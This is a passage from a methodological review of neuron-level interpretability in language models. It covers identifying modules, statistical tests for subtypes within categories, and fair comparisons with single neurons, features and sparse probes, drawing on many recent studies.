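The other modules cover a wide range of small tasks:

| Function | Neurons | End of the prompt | Top prediction | Prediction after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose "is" or "are" after "there" | 9 | "five envelopes so that there" | are (100%) | is (65%) |
| Detect a plural "-s" | 9 | "Finally, some NGOs" | are (13%) | leaders (53%) |
| Multiply | 42 | "799 = 17 x" | 47 (100%) | 43 (51%) |
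| Suppress "fraction" | 2 | "we could conceivably give" | fractions (21%) | fractions (74%) |

On new prompts, at least one module passed all three tests 10.3% of the time. The share fell as the researchers demanded more:

| Requirement | Prompts explained |
|---|---|
| At least one layer | 10.3% |
| At least four layers | 8.7% |
| At least twelve layers | 3.3% |
| At least one layer, with at most 16 neurons in the module | 6.7% |
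| At least eight layers, with at most 16 neurons in the module | 2.5% |

With thousands of modules and many sets of layers to try, some modules would pass by luck. Shilov and colleagues estimated how many by swapping neurons between modules within each layer, which keeps each module's size, the layers it spans and how often each neuron appears. In the million-prompt comparison of scoring methods, coverage was 2.91% for the shuffled modules and 9.94% for the real ones. The grouping matters, although almost a third of the coverage did not depend on it. A shuffled module might pass because it contains one powerful neuron, like the one in the copying module.

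The researchers report this baseline only for explanations of at least one layer, so the 3.3% for twelve or more layers is harder to interpret, though shuffled modules would presumably pass that test much less often.

Small changes to the attribution score had little effect on coverage. Coverage was 8.88% when the researchers used the gradient for the actual next word instead of the model's top prediction, and 8.74% when they used the gap between the model's top two predictions. Standardising the activations gave 9.04%.

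Most of the modules relate to particular words or phrases rather than categories of text. A language model sorted 5,281 modules, all found at one resolution, by what they seemed to do. It assigned 42.3% to common phrases such as "each other" and 19.5% to suppressing a particular word, as in the "fraction" example. Grammar modules were only 2.9% of the total but covered 15.3% of the prompts that the modules explained. Modules for topics such as football or abstract algebra, the closest to a category like "programming", were 9% of the total and covered 3% of those prompts. The researchers warn that these labels may be inaccurate or too broad. Even so, the causal evidence is much stronger for modules that determine the next word than for modules that represent a kind of text.

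### Prompts ending in "an" that survive the removal

Removing the six neurons of the "an" module changed most of the 8,000 predictions but hardly affected a small group. Shilov and colleagues mention common expressions such as "to give you an", which the model completes with "example" with or without the module. These prompts have the same label as the rest and call for the same grammatical choice, but the model's answers to them don't depend on the module. Ablation revealed this variation within the category without anyone labelling the two kinds of prompt beforehand. Removing one neuron at a time would probably have missed it, because that barely affects even the prompts that do depend on the module.

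The model may complete fixed expressions with other neurons, such as those in the modules for common phrases. In that case the surviving prompts would be a subtype with its own mechanism. But the module may also contribute as much to these prompts as to the others, without being needed. Suppose that in the invented model above, a familiar expression adds another 8 logits to the lead of "essential". Removing the module still cuts the lead by 12 logits, from 16 to 4, but the probability falls only from almost 100% to 98%, and the divergence is about 0.02.

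Measuring the change in logits would help separate these explanations. If the lead of vowel words shrank as much in "to give you an" as in other prompts, the module would have the same effect in both. Another test would be to remove a module for common phrases and see whether only the predictions in fixed expressions get worse. The researchers report neither test, and they do not say how many of the 8,000 prompts survived or whether all the survivors were fixed expressions.

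*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* also shows signs of variation. It identified the most influential 10% of neurons on each of 1,000 examples of a task, then measured what percentage of these neurons were also influential on at least half of the other examples. The median was only about 4%, which for Gemma-2-2B would be roughly 1,000 of an example's 24,000 influential neurons. Removing the shared neurons still harmed most tasks more than removing random ones.

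Low overlap may mean that a task has subtypes, but noisy attribution scores would also produce it. The threshold of one half makes these explanations hard to tell apart. If a subtype makes up 40% of the examples and always uses the same neurons, those neurons won't reach the threshold unless enough other examples use them too, so they look as inconsistent as neurons selected by noise. Grouping the examples by the neurons they share would be more informative than counting the neurons common to most of them.

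### Problems with setting neurons to zero

Shilov and colleagues use zero ablation, which can do damage of its own. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that setting between 71% and 95% of the connections between components to zero reduced accuracy to below 0.4% in all models with at least 410 million parameters. Using average values instead resulted in accuracy between 14% and 68%.

Such damage makes the sufficiency test harder to pass, so the low divergence with only ten neurons left in six layers is more convincing. But it makes the necessity and layer-necessity tests easier to pass. Shilov and colleagues removed random neurons for comparison, which is a weak control for this because a random neuron is often nearly inactive, so setting it to zero changes little. Neurons with equally high activations but low attribution scores would be a better control.

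Yavuz found a group of neurons that passes the usual checks without carrying any information about the question. Qwen3-0.6B had to choose the capital of a country from two options. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the correct answer's lead over the wrong one by 27%, while doing the same to 12 random neurons had almost no effect. Zeroing the selected neurons had a similar effect on new questions. But when Yavuz replaced their activations with those from questions about other countries, the lead hardly changed. The activations were nearly the same for every question, with a typical size of 2.53 and a typical deviation of 0.12. The model needed a roughly constant signal from these neurons, and setting them to zero removed it.

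Yavuz picked these neurons partly by multiplying activation by gradient, much as Shilov and colleagues do. This score estimates the effect of zeroing a neuron, so neurons with large, steady activations tend to score highly. Excluding the "always on" neurons removes the most extreme cases but could leave neurons that are steady within one category. However, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* reached the same conclusions when it repeated its experiments with mean ablation, which replaces activations with their averages instead of zeros.

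For subtypes, the source of the replacement values is important. A module that is equally active on all writing could pass the necessity test on every story and business letter, but the result would show nothing about the difference between them. A more relevant test replaces the module's activations with those it has on business letters while the model is continuing a story. If the continuation stays the same, the test gives no evidence that the module carries a difference that affects the continuation. The researcher should also try values from other stories, to check that any change isn't just due to disturbing the model.

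### What the tests leave out

Both the attributions and the ablations cover only the final token of each prompt. In "2+5=", some neurons may process the digits where they appear, and others may add them at the equals sign. The method can find only the second group. It would also miss a module that detects early in a text that the text is a contract and passes this information on through attention.

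The sufficiency test covers only the MLP neurons in the layers tested. When Shilov and colleagues kept six neurons for "an", the attention heads and the MLPs in the other 26 layers worked as usual. The six neurons can replace the full MLPs in their own layers, but they could not select "essential" without the rest of the model. Modules that pass in only one layer explain even less of a prediction.

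Frequent behaviours are also easier to discover. The method links two neurons only if they are important together on at least five prompts. If a subtype appears once in a million texts, ten million prompts would include about ten examples, and two neurons would both have to rank in the top five on half of them. Limiting each neuron to one module at each resolution can also hide groups. The method may find no module for a subtype because there are too few examples, the attribution score is unreliable or the graph is poorly divided, so the subtype could still have its own small group of neurons.

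## Finding and confirming subtypes within one category

To find subtypes, a researcher clusters inputs by their module scores. The "an" prompts that survived ablation are one candidate subtype, but a candidate has to pass several further tests. The full procedure has five steps:

1. Divide the category's texts at random into three sets, keeping texts from the same document together. Find the modules in the first set, then fix their members, their weights and the values used for standardising.
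2. Score the texts in the second set with these fixed modules.
3. Test whether the scores form separate groups or vary gradually.
4. Check whether length, template, topic or particular tokens account for the groups.
5. Assign the texts in the third set to the groups, and test whether the groups predict a label or behaviour that played no part in the earlier steps.

### Separate groups or a gradual change

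Modules within a category do not by themselves show that the category has subtypes. In the twenty-unit example, the two subtypes produce correlations of 0.2 within each set of units and −0.2 between the sets. The correlations would be exactly the same if there were no subtypes and each text had a position on a continuous scale with a standard deviation of 0.5, with the A units rising and the B units falling as the position increased. WGCNA or Leiden would therefore find the same two modules in both cases. Only the distribution of the scores can show whether the texts form groups.

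Plots can mislead researchers looking for subtypes. With 20 module scores there are 190 pairs to plot, and a researcher who checks them all will probably find one with a gap that suggests subtypes. t-SNE, a popular method for drawing high-dimensional data in two dimensions, is designed to keep near neighbours together and can produce separate clumps from data with no groups. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues, 2026) models one concept as several clusters and illustrates them with plots of this kind, coloured by k-means group.

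Colouring the points by cluster makes the division look more convincing than it is. With two clusters, k-means splits a single normal distribution at its mean. The averages of the two halves are then 1.6 standard deviations apart, or 2.6 times the standard deviation within each half, and the difference would be highly significant in a t-test on a few dozen texts. The test is circular because the algorithm split the texts using the same score that the test compares.

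### Comparing one group with two

A mixture model treats the scores as draws from several normal distributions. For one score $s$ and two groups with the same spread, the density is

$$f(s) = \pi\,\phi(s;\mu_1,\sigma) + (1-\pi)\,\phi(s;\mu_2,\sigma)$$

where $\phi$ is the normal density, $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the group means, $\sigma$ is the spread and $\pi$ is the first group's share of the texts. Two groups always fit at least as well as one, so the researcher needs a criterion that penalises extra parameters. The usual choice is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

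$$\text{BIC} = p\ln n - 2\ln L$$

Here $p$ is the number of parameters, $n$ is the number of texts and $L$ is the likelihood of the scores under the fitted model. Lower values of the criterion are better. A one-group model has two parameters and a two-group model has four, so with 1,000 texts the second group must raise $\ln L$ by at least 6.9 to be worth including.

The method can detect groups that don't appear as separate peaks in a histogram. When the noise in the twenty units is independent, the mean of the A units separates the subtypes by 3.2 standard deviations and the histogram has two peaks. At a noise correlation of 0.3, the separation falls to 1.6. Two equally common normal groups need a separation of more than 2 to produce two peaks, so the histogram has only one. BIC would still favour two groups, but only with a few thousand texts.

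BIC can also favour groups that don't exist, because it only compares the models that the researcher supplies. For example, if 1,000 texts are spread evenly along a scale from informal to formal, two normal curves side by side fit them better than one, so BIC favours two groups by more than 100 points even though the scale has no gap. A skewed distribution causes the same problem. The comparison should therefore include single groups with flat and skewed shapes. A dip test measures how far the scores are from the nearest distribution with one peak. It doesn't assume normality, but it cannot detect subtypes that overlap enough to form a single peak.

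### Testing against a single cluster

The researcher can also check how well the same clustering would do on data with only one group. To do this, they fit a single normal distribution to the module scores, draw many artificial datasets of the same size from it, and cluster each one the same way as the real data. A useful statistic is the share of variance that remains within clusters.

If a score comes from a single normal group, splitting the texts in two leaves about 36% of the variance within the halves, so a clustering that "explains 64% of the variance" may have found no real subtypes. In the twenty-unit example with independent noise, splitting the texts along the difference between the A and B means leaves only 16%, far below the 36% expected from a single group. With only the A mean and a noise correlation of 0.3, the split leaves 34%. Chance moves this figure by about 3 percentage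 points with 100 texts and 1 point with 1,000, so 100 texts are too few to distinguish these real subtypes from a single group.

The artificial data must preserve the correlations between module scores. Suppose 20 scores all correlate at 0.5 because they all rise with text length. The texts then form one elongated cloud, and cutting it across the middle removes about 33% of the variance. Shuffling each score separately would make the cloud round, and the same cut would remove only about 3%. Compared with this null model, the original texts would seem to contain groups even though they don't. Shuffling is suitable when testing for modules, where the question is whether units are correlated at all. When testing for subtypes, the question is whether the texts are more clustered than a single cloud with the same correlations.

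Even this test assumes that a single group is normally distributed, so the evenly spread texts would fail it too. A fairer comparison would use artificial data drawn from a flat or skewed distribution that fits the scores.

### Confounds and new predictions

Groups may be real but reflect a property irrelevant to the study, such as text length. Suppose 80% of the contracts in a sample are long and 80% of the stories are short. A module that responds only to length then separates contracts from stories with an AUC of 0.80, but its AUC among long texts alone is 0.5. A simple check is to repeat the comparison within narrow ranges of length, or within a single source website or prompt template if those might explain the groups.

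To check whether the groups reflect token identity, the researcher can train a classifier to predict them from word counts alone. If it succeeds, the groups may depend on vocabulary, although real subtypes such as stories and contracts also differ in vocabulary. Paraphrasing the texts gives better evidence. If a paraphrased contract moves to the story group, the modules were probably responding to particular words. Topic needs a similar check, for example with stories about contracts and contracts for publishing stories.

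The last step is to test whether the groups help predict anything else, such as a human judgement of genre, the model's error rate on a later question, or the effect of ablating a module. The model's next-token probabilities at the same position are a weaker choice because the model computes them from the recorded activations, so some relationship is almost guaranteed. The baseline should be a prediction from length, source and word counts, because groups that merely track one of these could easily beat chance.

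### Patient groups within a diagnosis

The approach comes from medicine, where researchers look for molecular subtypes among patients with the same diagnosis. The diagnosis corresponds to the category. Wu, McLachlan and Pyne (2026), in *Module-structured mixture factor models for molecular subtype discovery in transcriptomic data*, analysed samples from 493 patients with rheumatoid arthritis and 292 with lupus. They kept the 3,000 genes whose activity varied most, grouped them by correlation and discarded small modules, which left 979 genes in 19 modules.

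Their mixture model describes the activity of gene $j$ in patient $i$, who belongs to cluster $k$, as

$$x_{ij} = \delta_j + \alpha_{k,c(j)} + \mathbf{b}_j^\top\mathbf{u}_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

The first term is the gene's baseline. The second is how much the cluster raises or lowers the gene's whole module, $c(j)$. The third uses a few hidden factors, $\mathbf{u}_i$, to let genes vary together for reasons unrelated to the clusters, and the last is noise. The third term would help with neurons too, because the hidden factors could absorb shared variation from length instead of letting it create clusters. Genes in the same module share a loading direction, which reduces the number of loading parameters from 7,832 to about 1,131 with eight factors.

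BIC selected nine clusters. Five contained only arthritis patients and four only lupus patients, although the model did not use the diagnoses. This separation is only a partial check on the clusters, because differences in sample handling could also produce it and it does not test the divisions within each disease. One arthritis cluster, with 66 patients, was distinctive because a module linked to inflammation was much less active and another module was much more active. The lupus clusters differed mainly in how strongly similar modules were suppressed, and a mixture of normal distributions could produce such clusters by dividing a continuum.

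The clusters also depended on how Wu and colleagues built the modules. When they used WGCNA on the same genes, they got three modules instead of 19, and BIC then selected four patient clusters, each containing both diseases. The model with 19 modules fitted much better, so the coarse modules had probably lost information, but a better fit does not establish that there are nine kinds of patient. The paper reports no second group of patients, no prediction of how the disease progressed and no test against a single cluster. A study of language models would most need to add these checks.

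### Hidden subclasses in image classifiers

Researchers have confirmed unlabelled subtypes more directly in image classifiers. In *No Subclass Left Behind*, Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) studied hidden stratification, in which a classifier performs well on a class overall but poorly on some unlabelled part of it. They trained a classifier on the broad classes, clustered each class's images by their activations in the last hidden layer, and trained a second classifier to do well on the worst-performing cluster.

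One of their tasks was to classify skin lesions as benign or malignant. Almost half of the benign images contained a brightly coloured patch, which made them easy to recognise, and the activations separated these images from the others. In 70% of runs, the clustering also divided the benign images without a patch. In one of the resulting clusters, at least 77% of the lesions had needed a biopsy for diagnosis, compared with fewer than 7% in each of the others. The classifier had an AUC of 0.957 overall but only 0.875 when the benign images were limited to the biopsy cases. The clustering used neither the biopsy records nor any label for the patches, so the biopsy result meets the requirement for a new prediction well, except that the cluster did not appear in 30% of runs.

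Whether a feature counts as a confound depends on the question. For a doctor, a coloured patch is an artefact of the photograph, but it matters to a researcher studying the classifier because it marks a real difference in how the network processes benign images.

Retraining on the clusters raised accuracy on the worst subclass from 63.3% to 76.2% for birds on unusual backgrounds, and from 40.3% to 53.7% for hair colour in photographs of faces, where blond men were rare. It brought no clear improvement on the skin images. The gain of up to 22 percentage points reported in the abstract is for the birds when the validation images contained more of the rare combinations. Training with true subclass labels raised accuracy on the faces to 89.3%. In an extension in the same paper, clusters from a different, pretrained image network raised it to 87.3%, but that network did worse than the original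 on the other datasets. Whether a subtype appears can therefore depend on which activations the researcher clusters.

A useful cluster can still match a subtype poorly. Water birds on land made up 5% of their class, and in every run the best cluster for them contained at least 91% of these images. But the guaranteed precision was only 19%, so up to 81% of the images in that cluster could be something else. Sohoni and colleagues also found that k-means and ordinary mixture models often missed small clusters, even well-separated ones, while setting the number of clusters too high produced spurious ones. They deliberately made too many clusters and filtered out the weak ones. A study of rare subtypes of text would face the same difficulty.

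Sohoni and colleagues also make a theoretical argument that applies to language models. If two subclasses have the same distribution of activations in the last hidden layer, the classifier must perform equally well on both, because its answer depends only on those activations. A gap in accuracy therefore implies some difference in the activations. The reverse does not hold, since a network can represent a difference that does not affect its answer.

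### Kinds of grammatical agreement

When smaller parts of a category are labeled, researchers can also test how far those parts use the same units. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026) studied 67 grammatical phenomena in seven language models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. Each phenomenon had 1,000 pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. For each phenomenon, they selected the 1% of residual-stream coordinates whose absolute activations best distinguished the two at the final token.

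These units were consistent across sentences. Between 63% and 95% of the units selected from one half of the pairs were also selected from the other half, compared with about 1% by chance. When the researchers randomly labelled half of a set of grammatical sentences as ungrammatical, the overlap was also about 1%, so sentence templates and unusually active units cannot explain the result.

They then compared the units for different phenomena:

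| Kind of agreement | Overlap within the same kind | With other kinds of agreement | With other grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun ("these books") | 68.9% | 22.1% | 8.2% |
| Subject and verb ("dogs bark") | 40.3% | 23.2% | 6.8% |
| Pronoun and antecedent ("Mary… herself") | 23.1% | 15.3% | 5.7% |

The units for one kind of agreement overlap about three times as much with the units for other kinds of agreement as with those for the rest of grammar, which supports agreement as a shared category. The evidence for other traditional categories is weaker. For example, phenomena involving quantifiers share only 2.1% of their units with each other, less than they share with other kinds of phenomena.

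The table also shows considerable variation within agreement. More than three-quarters of the units selected for one kind of agreement are not selected for another. Noisy selection cannot explain most of this difference, because the overlap between halves is high. Some of the highest overlaps are between near-duplicates. The two phenomena with the most overlap, at 86%, both involve whether a determiner matches its noun in number, and differ only in which of the two words changes.

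It is less certain how much of the shared part is specific to grammar. As a control, the researchers replaced nouns or verbs with others of similar length and frequency, which changed the meaning but kept the sentence grammatical. The units that responded to these changes had a 13.3% overlap with the agreement units, only slightly less than the 15.3% overlap between pronoun agreement and other kinds of agreement.

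The Chinese results provide weaker support than the English ones. In Gemma 3 4B, the only model tested on Chinese, agreement between classifiers and nouns shared 0.5% of its units with other kinds of agreement, below the 1% expected by chance and the 2.1% it shared with other phenomena. The two kinds of pronoun agreement shared slightly more units with other kinds of agreement than with other phenomena, but no more than 2.5%. In Russian, the overlap between kinds of agreement was 22% to 26%, compared with 16% to 19% for other grammar.

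In a comparison of subject–verb agreement across languages, the overlap ranged from none for Tamil and Breton to 72% for Serbo-Croatian and Czech. Across 57 languages, it correlated with grammatical similarity at 0.46. Dividing these languages into a few subtypes could hide this gradual variation.

Ablating the selected units reduced accuracy by an average of 7.6 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for random units, but the effect varied from 20.9 points in Gemma to 0.8 in DeepSeek. Each ablation tested the units selected for one phenomenon, so the results do not show that the units shared by different kinds of agreement caused these drops. The study also selects units one at a time, without grouping them into modules. Because it selects them using labelled sentences, it can measure differences between known kinds of agreement but cannot discover new ones.

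### Kinds of harmful request

An exploratory analysis compared seven kinds of harmful request, including violence, hate speech and invasion of privacy, in Olmo 3 7B, an open model with released checkpoints from throughout training. For each kind, the researchers calculated a direction by subtracting the mean activation on harmless requests from the mean activation on harmful ones. They also calculated a general direction from a balanced mixture of all seven kinds, and repeated the process at 39 points in training.

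The directions for violence and non-violent crime were among the closest to the general direction. Discrimination was further away, and privacy was the furthest, with hate speech somewhat closer than privacy. This order appeared within the first few thousand training steps and stayed broadly stable. When the developers fine-tuned the model to follow instructions, privacy and hate speech moved somewhat closer to the general direction, but all seven directions remained separate.

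The directions all start from the same harmless requests, so some agreement between them is guaranteed. If the seven harmful means and the harmless mean were all equally far from each other, any two of the seven directions would have a cosine similarity of 0.5, and each would have a similarity of 0.76 with the general direction. Values like these would therefore not indicate a common representation of harm. The order of the seven is more informative because the shared starting point does not explain why privacy is further away than violence.

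The pattern might come from the wording of the requests, since part of it was visible before training, when a model can respond only to surface properties of the text. The directions also distinguished harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in the untrained model. After the researchers had a language model reword the test requests, the AUC at early checkpoints fell to between 0.6 and 0.8 for some kinds of harm but stayed near its maximum for violence and privacy, so the rewording had evidently left some clues in place.

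Like the study of agreement, this analysis starts from known labels. It shows that "harmful" covers several related patterns. Because it compares directions rather than building modules, it doesn't show which groups of units produce those patterns, or whether a category such as privacy requests has subtypes of its own.

### Varied concepts in steering

Research on steering comes closer to looking for unlabelled variation. Researchers steer a model towards a behaviour by adding a vector to its activations, and this vector is usually the average difference between activations for responses with and without the behaviour. The average works poorly if the right direction varies between inputs.

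Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, measured this variation for 20 concepts, such as apathy and a habit of describing everything in terms of cooking. They combined five pairs of contrasting prompts with 100 questions, which gave 500 difference vectors for each concept at each layer. They define a concept's granularity as

$$G = \frac{\gamma}{A}$$

where $\gamma$ is the average cosine similarity between vectors from the same question and $A$ is the average over all pairs of vectors. A value near 1 means that the direction is the same for every question. A higher value means that the prompts agree within a question but the direction changes between questions.

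Concepts with higher granularity were harder to steer with a single vector. The correlation between granularity and the best steering score was −0.46, so granularity accounts for about a fifth of the variation. Robertson and colleagues also argue that even difficult concepts often have a useful single direction that is just hard to find. A concept can therefore vary internally and still have a single direction that works reasonably well.

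Granularity does not distinguish subtypes from gradual change. Suppose half the questions need one direction and half need a perpendicular one. Without noise, $\gamma$ is 1, and $A$ is about 0.5 because half of all pairs point the same way and half are perpendicular, so $G$ is about 2. Directions spread evenly across a 160-degree arc also give a $G$ of about 2.

Some steering methods divide inputs into clusters. *IDEEA* (2026) uses k-means to cluster examples with and without a behaviour, pairs the clusters, and chooses a steering direction for each new input based on where its activations lie. Better steering would not prove that the clusters are real, because several directions can also approximate a gradual change more closely than a single direction can. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) explains unstable steering through geometry that differs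 from sample to sample, which does not require separate groups.

No published study appears to carry out the whole procedure on a language model. The steering studies group inputs or directions instead of units, and the studies of agreement and harmful requests use known labels. The co-clustering study split writing and programming into narrower modules but did not test whether those modules were subtypes.

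### A case where single features were enough

Other research suggests that modules may not always be necessary. In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) studied OpenVLA, a model that controls a robot arm using camera images and written instructions. They recorded 500 attempts at ten household tasks, with about half the attempts failing, and looked for single sparse-autoencoder features that were highly active in failures or in successes. Of the 30 attempts with the highest scores for feature 480, 29 failed, and in those the robot typically stalled close to the object it was supposed to move. The feature therefore picks out one kind of failure within the failure label.

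The researchers checked such patterns by having a vision-language model describe what happened as a feature's activity rose, then testing whether the description identified matching clips from new attempts. The average AUC was 0.76, compared with 0.58 when they shuffled the descriptions. But for one failure feature the AUC was 0.42, much worse than with shuffled descriptions.

Some of the features may respond to a difficult task instead of a kind of failure. The robot succeeded in only 12% of its attempts to put two moka pots on a stove. A feature that responded only to that task would have at most one success among 30 attempts about 11% of the time. Feature 480 is more convincing because its 29 failures came from four different tasks.

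## Comparing modules fairly with single neurons and features

Feature 480 picked out one kind of robot failure without any module, so researchers who claim that modules reveal more than single units need to compare the two on the same texts. Suppose a researcher believes that a module separates stories from business letters within the category "writing". They label some texts of each kind, set part of them aside, and compare the module score with seven baselines on the texts they set aside:

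| Baseline | Question it answers | Result that would count against modules |
|---|---|---|
| Random groups of equal size | Does it matter which units are in the group? | Random groups do as well |
| Best single neuron | Is a group necessary? | One neuron does as well |
| Best single feature | Does an existing dictionary already isolate the subtype? | One feature does as well |
| Sparse probe with as many units as the module | Does co-activity find better units than labels do? | The probe does as well with the same number of labels |
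| Full linear probe | How much information do the activations contain? | The module falls far short of the probe |
| Principal components | Do groups add anything to directions of variance? | The same number of components does as well |
| Direct clustering of inputs | Is it necessary to group units at all? | The clusters match the subtypes as well |

Random groups test the existence claim and, if the researcher ablates them too, the causal claim. The other baselines test the subtype claim. If modules perform slightly worse than a full linear probe, that would not count against them, because the probe is trained on subtype labels and can use every unit in the layer.

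### Keeping the comparison fair

The researcher has to choose the best neuron on the training texts and score it on the remaining texts. On 100 texts, 50 of each kind, the AUC of a useless neuron typically varies by about 0.06 around 0.5, so the best of 14,336 useless neurons would reach about 0.73 by chance. That is almost as high as the 0.76 of a real A unit in the twenty-unit example. The same rule applies to choosing the best module or feature. Each method should also get the same amount of tuning, unlike in the comparison by Deng and colleagues, who describe tuning only for full components.

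Random groups are too easy to beat if the researcher draws them from the whole layer, because most of their members will have nothing to do with writing. Drawing them from units that respond to the category makes the test stricter. In the twenty-unit example with independent noise, a random group of ten usually contains four to six A units. Its AUC for A against B is then between 0.5 and 0.67, compared with 0.99 for the ten A units.

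A sparse probe has an advantage over a simple average because it can give some units negative weights. In the twenty-unit example, it could subtract B units from A units to cancel much of the noise they share. Researchers can also allow negative weights on modules by fitting a small classifier to several module scores, but they must then count the units in all those modules when setting the size of the sparse probe.

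### When modules should win

Modules should do best when labels are scarce. Suppose that only the twenty units in the example, out of 14,336 in a layer, respond to the subtypes, and all noise is independent. A researcher selects the ten units with the largest difference in mean activation between A and B texts. With only ten labelled texts of each subtype, about eight of the selected units will be irrelevant ones whose means differed by chance, and the resulting score will have an AUC of about 0.67 on new texts. With 50 labelled texts of each subtype, all ten units will almost certainly be ones that respond to the subtypes, and the AUC will be 0.99. A module analysis groups units using unlabelled texts and needs labels only to identify the relevant module, so ten of each subtype are enough. A fair comparison should therefore report results for several numbers of labels.

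Without labels, the alternatives are principal components and direct clustering, and the irrelevant units make both harder. The squared distance between two texts averages 28,672 if they share a subtype and 28,692 if they don't. That difference of 20 is small compared with the typical variation of about 340 from pair to pair, so a graph that connects each text to its nearest neighbours would be almost useless. Principal components do better because they combine information from all the texts. Standard results for high-dimensional data imply that the first component would have an AUC of about 0.85 with 1,000 texts and above 0.99 with 10,000. With 500 texts, it would carry essentially no information about the subtypes.

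With 1,000 texts, ten A units that correlate with each other at about 0.2 would still stand out from the chance correlations, which reach about 0.18. But modules lose this advantage if the difference is spread over many units. Suppose 2,000 units each shift by 0.1, which leaves the overall distance between the subtypes unchanged. Principal components would work as well as before, but two units of the same kind would correlate at only 0.0025, far too little to detect in 1,000 texts. Modules should therefore beat principal components when a few units carry most of the difference. Researchers don't know beforehand whether that is true of stories and business letters.

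### Sparse probing

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) used sparse probes to look for more than 100 properties in seven Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The properties included a file's programming language, a word's part of speech and a person's occupation. Checking every set of neurons is impractical, since a layer of 14,336 neurons has about $10^{35}$ sets of ten. The researchers therefore first kept the neurons whose mean activations differed most between texts with and without the property. For small sets, they then used an algorithm to find the provably best set among the remaining neurons. For larger sets, they repeatedly fitted a probe and discarded the neurons with the smallest weights.

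In the middle layers, single neurons seemed to be dedicated to broad contexts such as Python code. Early layers more often combined several polysemantic neurons to represent a property, such as the phrase "social security". In larger models, some properties gained their own neuron and others split into narrower properties. Gurnee and colleagues caution that no available method can prove a neuron has only one meaning.

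A researcher can find hints of a subtype even with a single-neuron probe. If half of the writing texts are stories, and a neuron is active on all the stories and no other texts, its precision as a detector of writing is 1 but its recall is 0.5. Gurnee and colleagues interpret high precision with low recall as a possible sign that the neuron represents something narrower than the label, such as French nouns instead of French. Low precision with high recall may mean the neuron represents something broader or is polysemantic. Feature absorption can also lower recall, so the researcher has to read the texts the unit misses.

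They also warn that averaging activations over a whole text makes a neuron for French nouns look the same as one for French verbs, since any French text contains both. Module scores built from such averages, as in the co-clustering study, have the same weakness.

### Why an L1 penalty chooses arbitrarily

A common way to obtain a sparse probe is to penalise the sum of the absolute weights, known as an $L_1$ penalty. Suppose two neurons have identical activations and the best prediction needs a total weight of 1. The probe can divide this weight between them in any proportion without changing its predictions. An $L_2$ penalty, which uses the sum of the squared weights, does distinguish between the possibilities:

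| Weights | $L_1$ penalty | $L_2$ penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 1 | 0.58 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The $L_2$ penalty is smallest for an equal division, but the $L_1$ penalty is the same for all three. If the neurons are only nearly identical, chance differences in the training texts can determine which one gets the weight, and the other often gets none. Suppose a category has three sets of ten near-duplicate neurons and the probe picks one from each set. Two probes trained on different samples will predict equally well, but the average Jaccard similarity between their lists of neurons will be only about 0.06.

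*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* looked for this problem in a real case. Earlier research had claimed that a small set of neurons detects and influences hallucination, in which a model gives answers that the facts don't support. The new study tested Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, a medical version of it, on 2,000 questions from each of three datasets: TriviaQA (general trivia), BioASQ (biomedicine) and NQ-Open (questions from web searches). The researchers generated ten answers to each question and kept only the questions that the model always got right or always got wrong. They trained an $L_1$-penalised probe on measures of how much each of 348,160 neurons contributed to its layer's output.

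The probes needed very few neurons. In Gemma, eight were enough for an AUC of 0.974 on BioASQ and nine for 0.811 on TriviaQA, though four reached only 0.628 on NQ-Open. The researchers then checked whether these neurons were special, using a separate run for TriviaQA that had selected ten:

| Dataset | Neurons selected | Correlated above 0.7 with an unselected neuron | Average Jaccard similarity between resamples | Also among the top neurons with an $L_2$ penalty |
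|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 10 | 7 | 0.47 | 1 |
| BioASQ | 8 | 8 | 0.69 | 2 |
| NQ-Open | 4 | 4 | 0.45 | 0 |

Of the 22 selected neurons, 19 had a close substitute that the probe had left out. The last column is weaker evidence than it looks because an $L_2$ penalty spreads weight over hundreds of thousands of neurons, so the top four or ten may themselves change from sample to sample. The results across datasets are more persuasive because the NQ-Open and BioASQ probes had no neurons in common, yet the NQ-Open probe had an AUC of 0.809 on BioASQ without retraining. The information must therefore be available from different sets of neurons.

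The causal evidence is thin. Setting the nine TriviaQA neurons to zero reduced Gemma's accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%, which the researchers report as statistically significant. But setting random neurons from the same layers to zero reduced accuracy to 48.2%, more than half as large a drop. The significance test compared the ablated model with the intact one, not with the random control. In MedGemma, ablating the selected neurons reduced accuracy on BioASQ from 48.6% to 47.7%, while accuracy with the random control was 50.4%.

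An unstable list of neurons can still make an accurate detector, so low stability does not by itself mean that a module would predict better. A module could add the other correlated neurons, including the substitutes that the probe discarded. The researcher should check this by resampling the texts for both methods, because modules can be unstable too. A fair sparse baseline should also include the elastic net, which combines the L1 and L2 penalties and tends to keep correlated neurons together.

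### The case for single neurons

The strongest evidence for starting with neurons comes from Arora and colleagues, whose agreement circuits needed no more neurons than SAE features. Neurons also avoid some problems of a learned dictionary, including reconstruction error, splitting and absorption. The researchers also used 50 questions about state capitals to test whether single neurons had recognisable roles in reasoning. One question asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, which requires the model to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin.

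Their method found 257 influential neurons for this question. The researchers picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them by hand into six groups, for "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Changing a group's strength changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of a different state.

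The six groups match those an earlier study found with transcoder features in another model. The researchers knew the earlier groups when they sorted the neurons, and they left out 234 of the 257, which makes the match less surprising. The steering results are better evidence that the groups have different roles.

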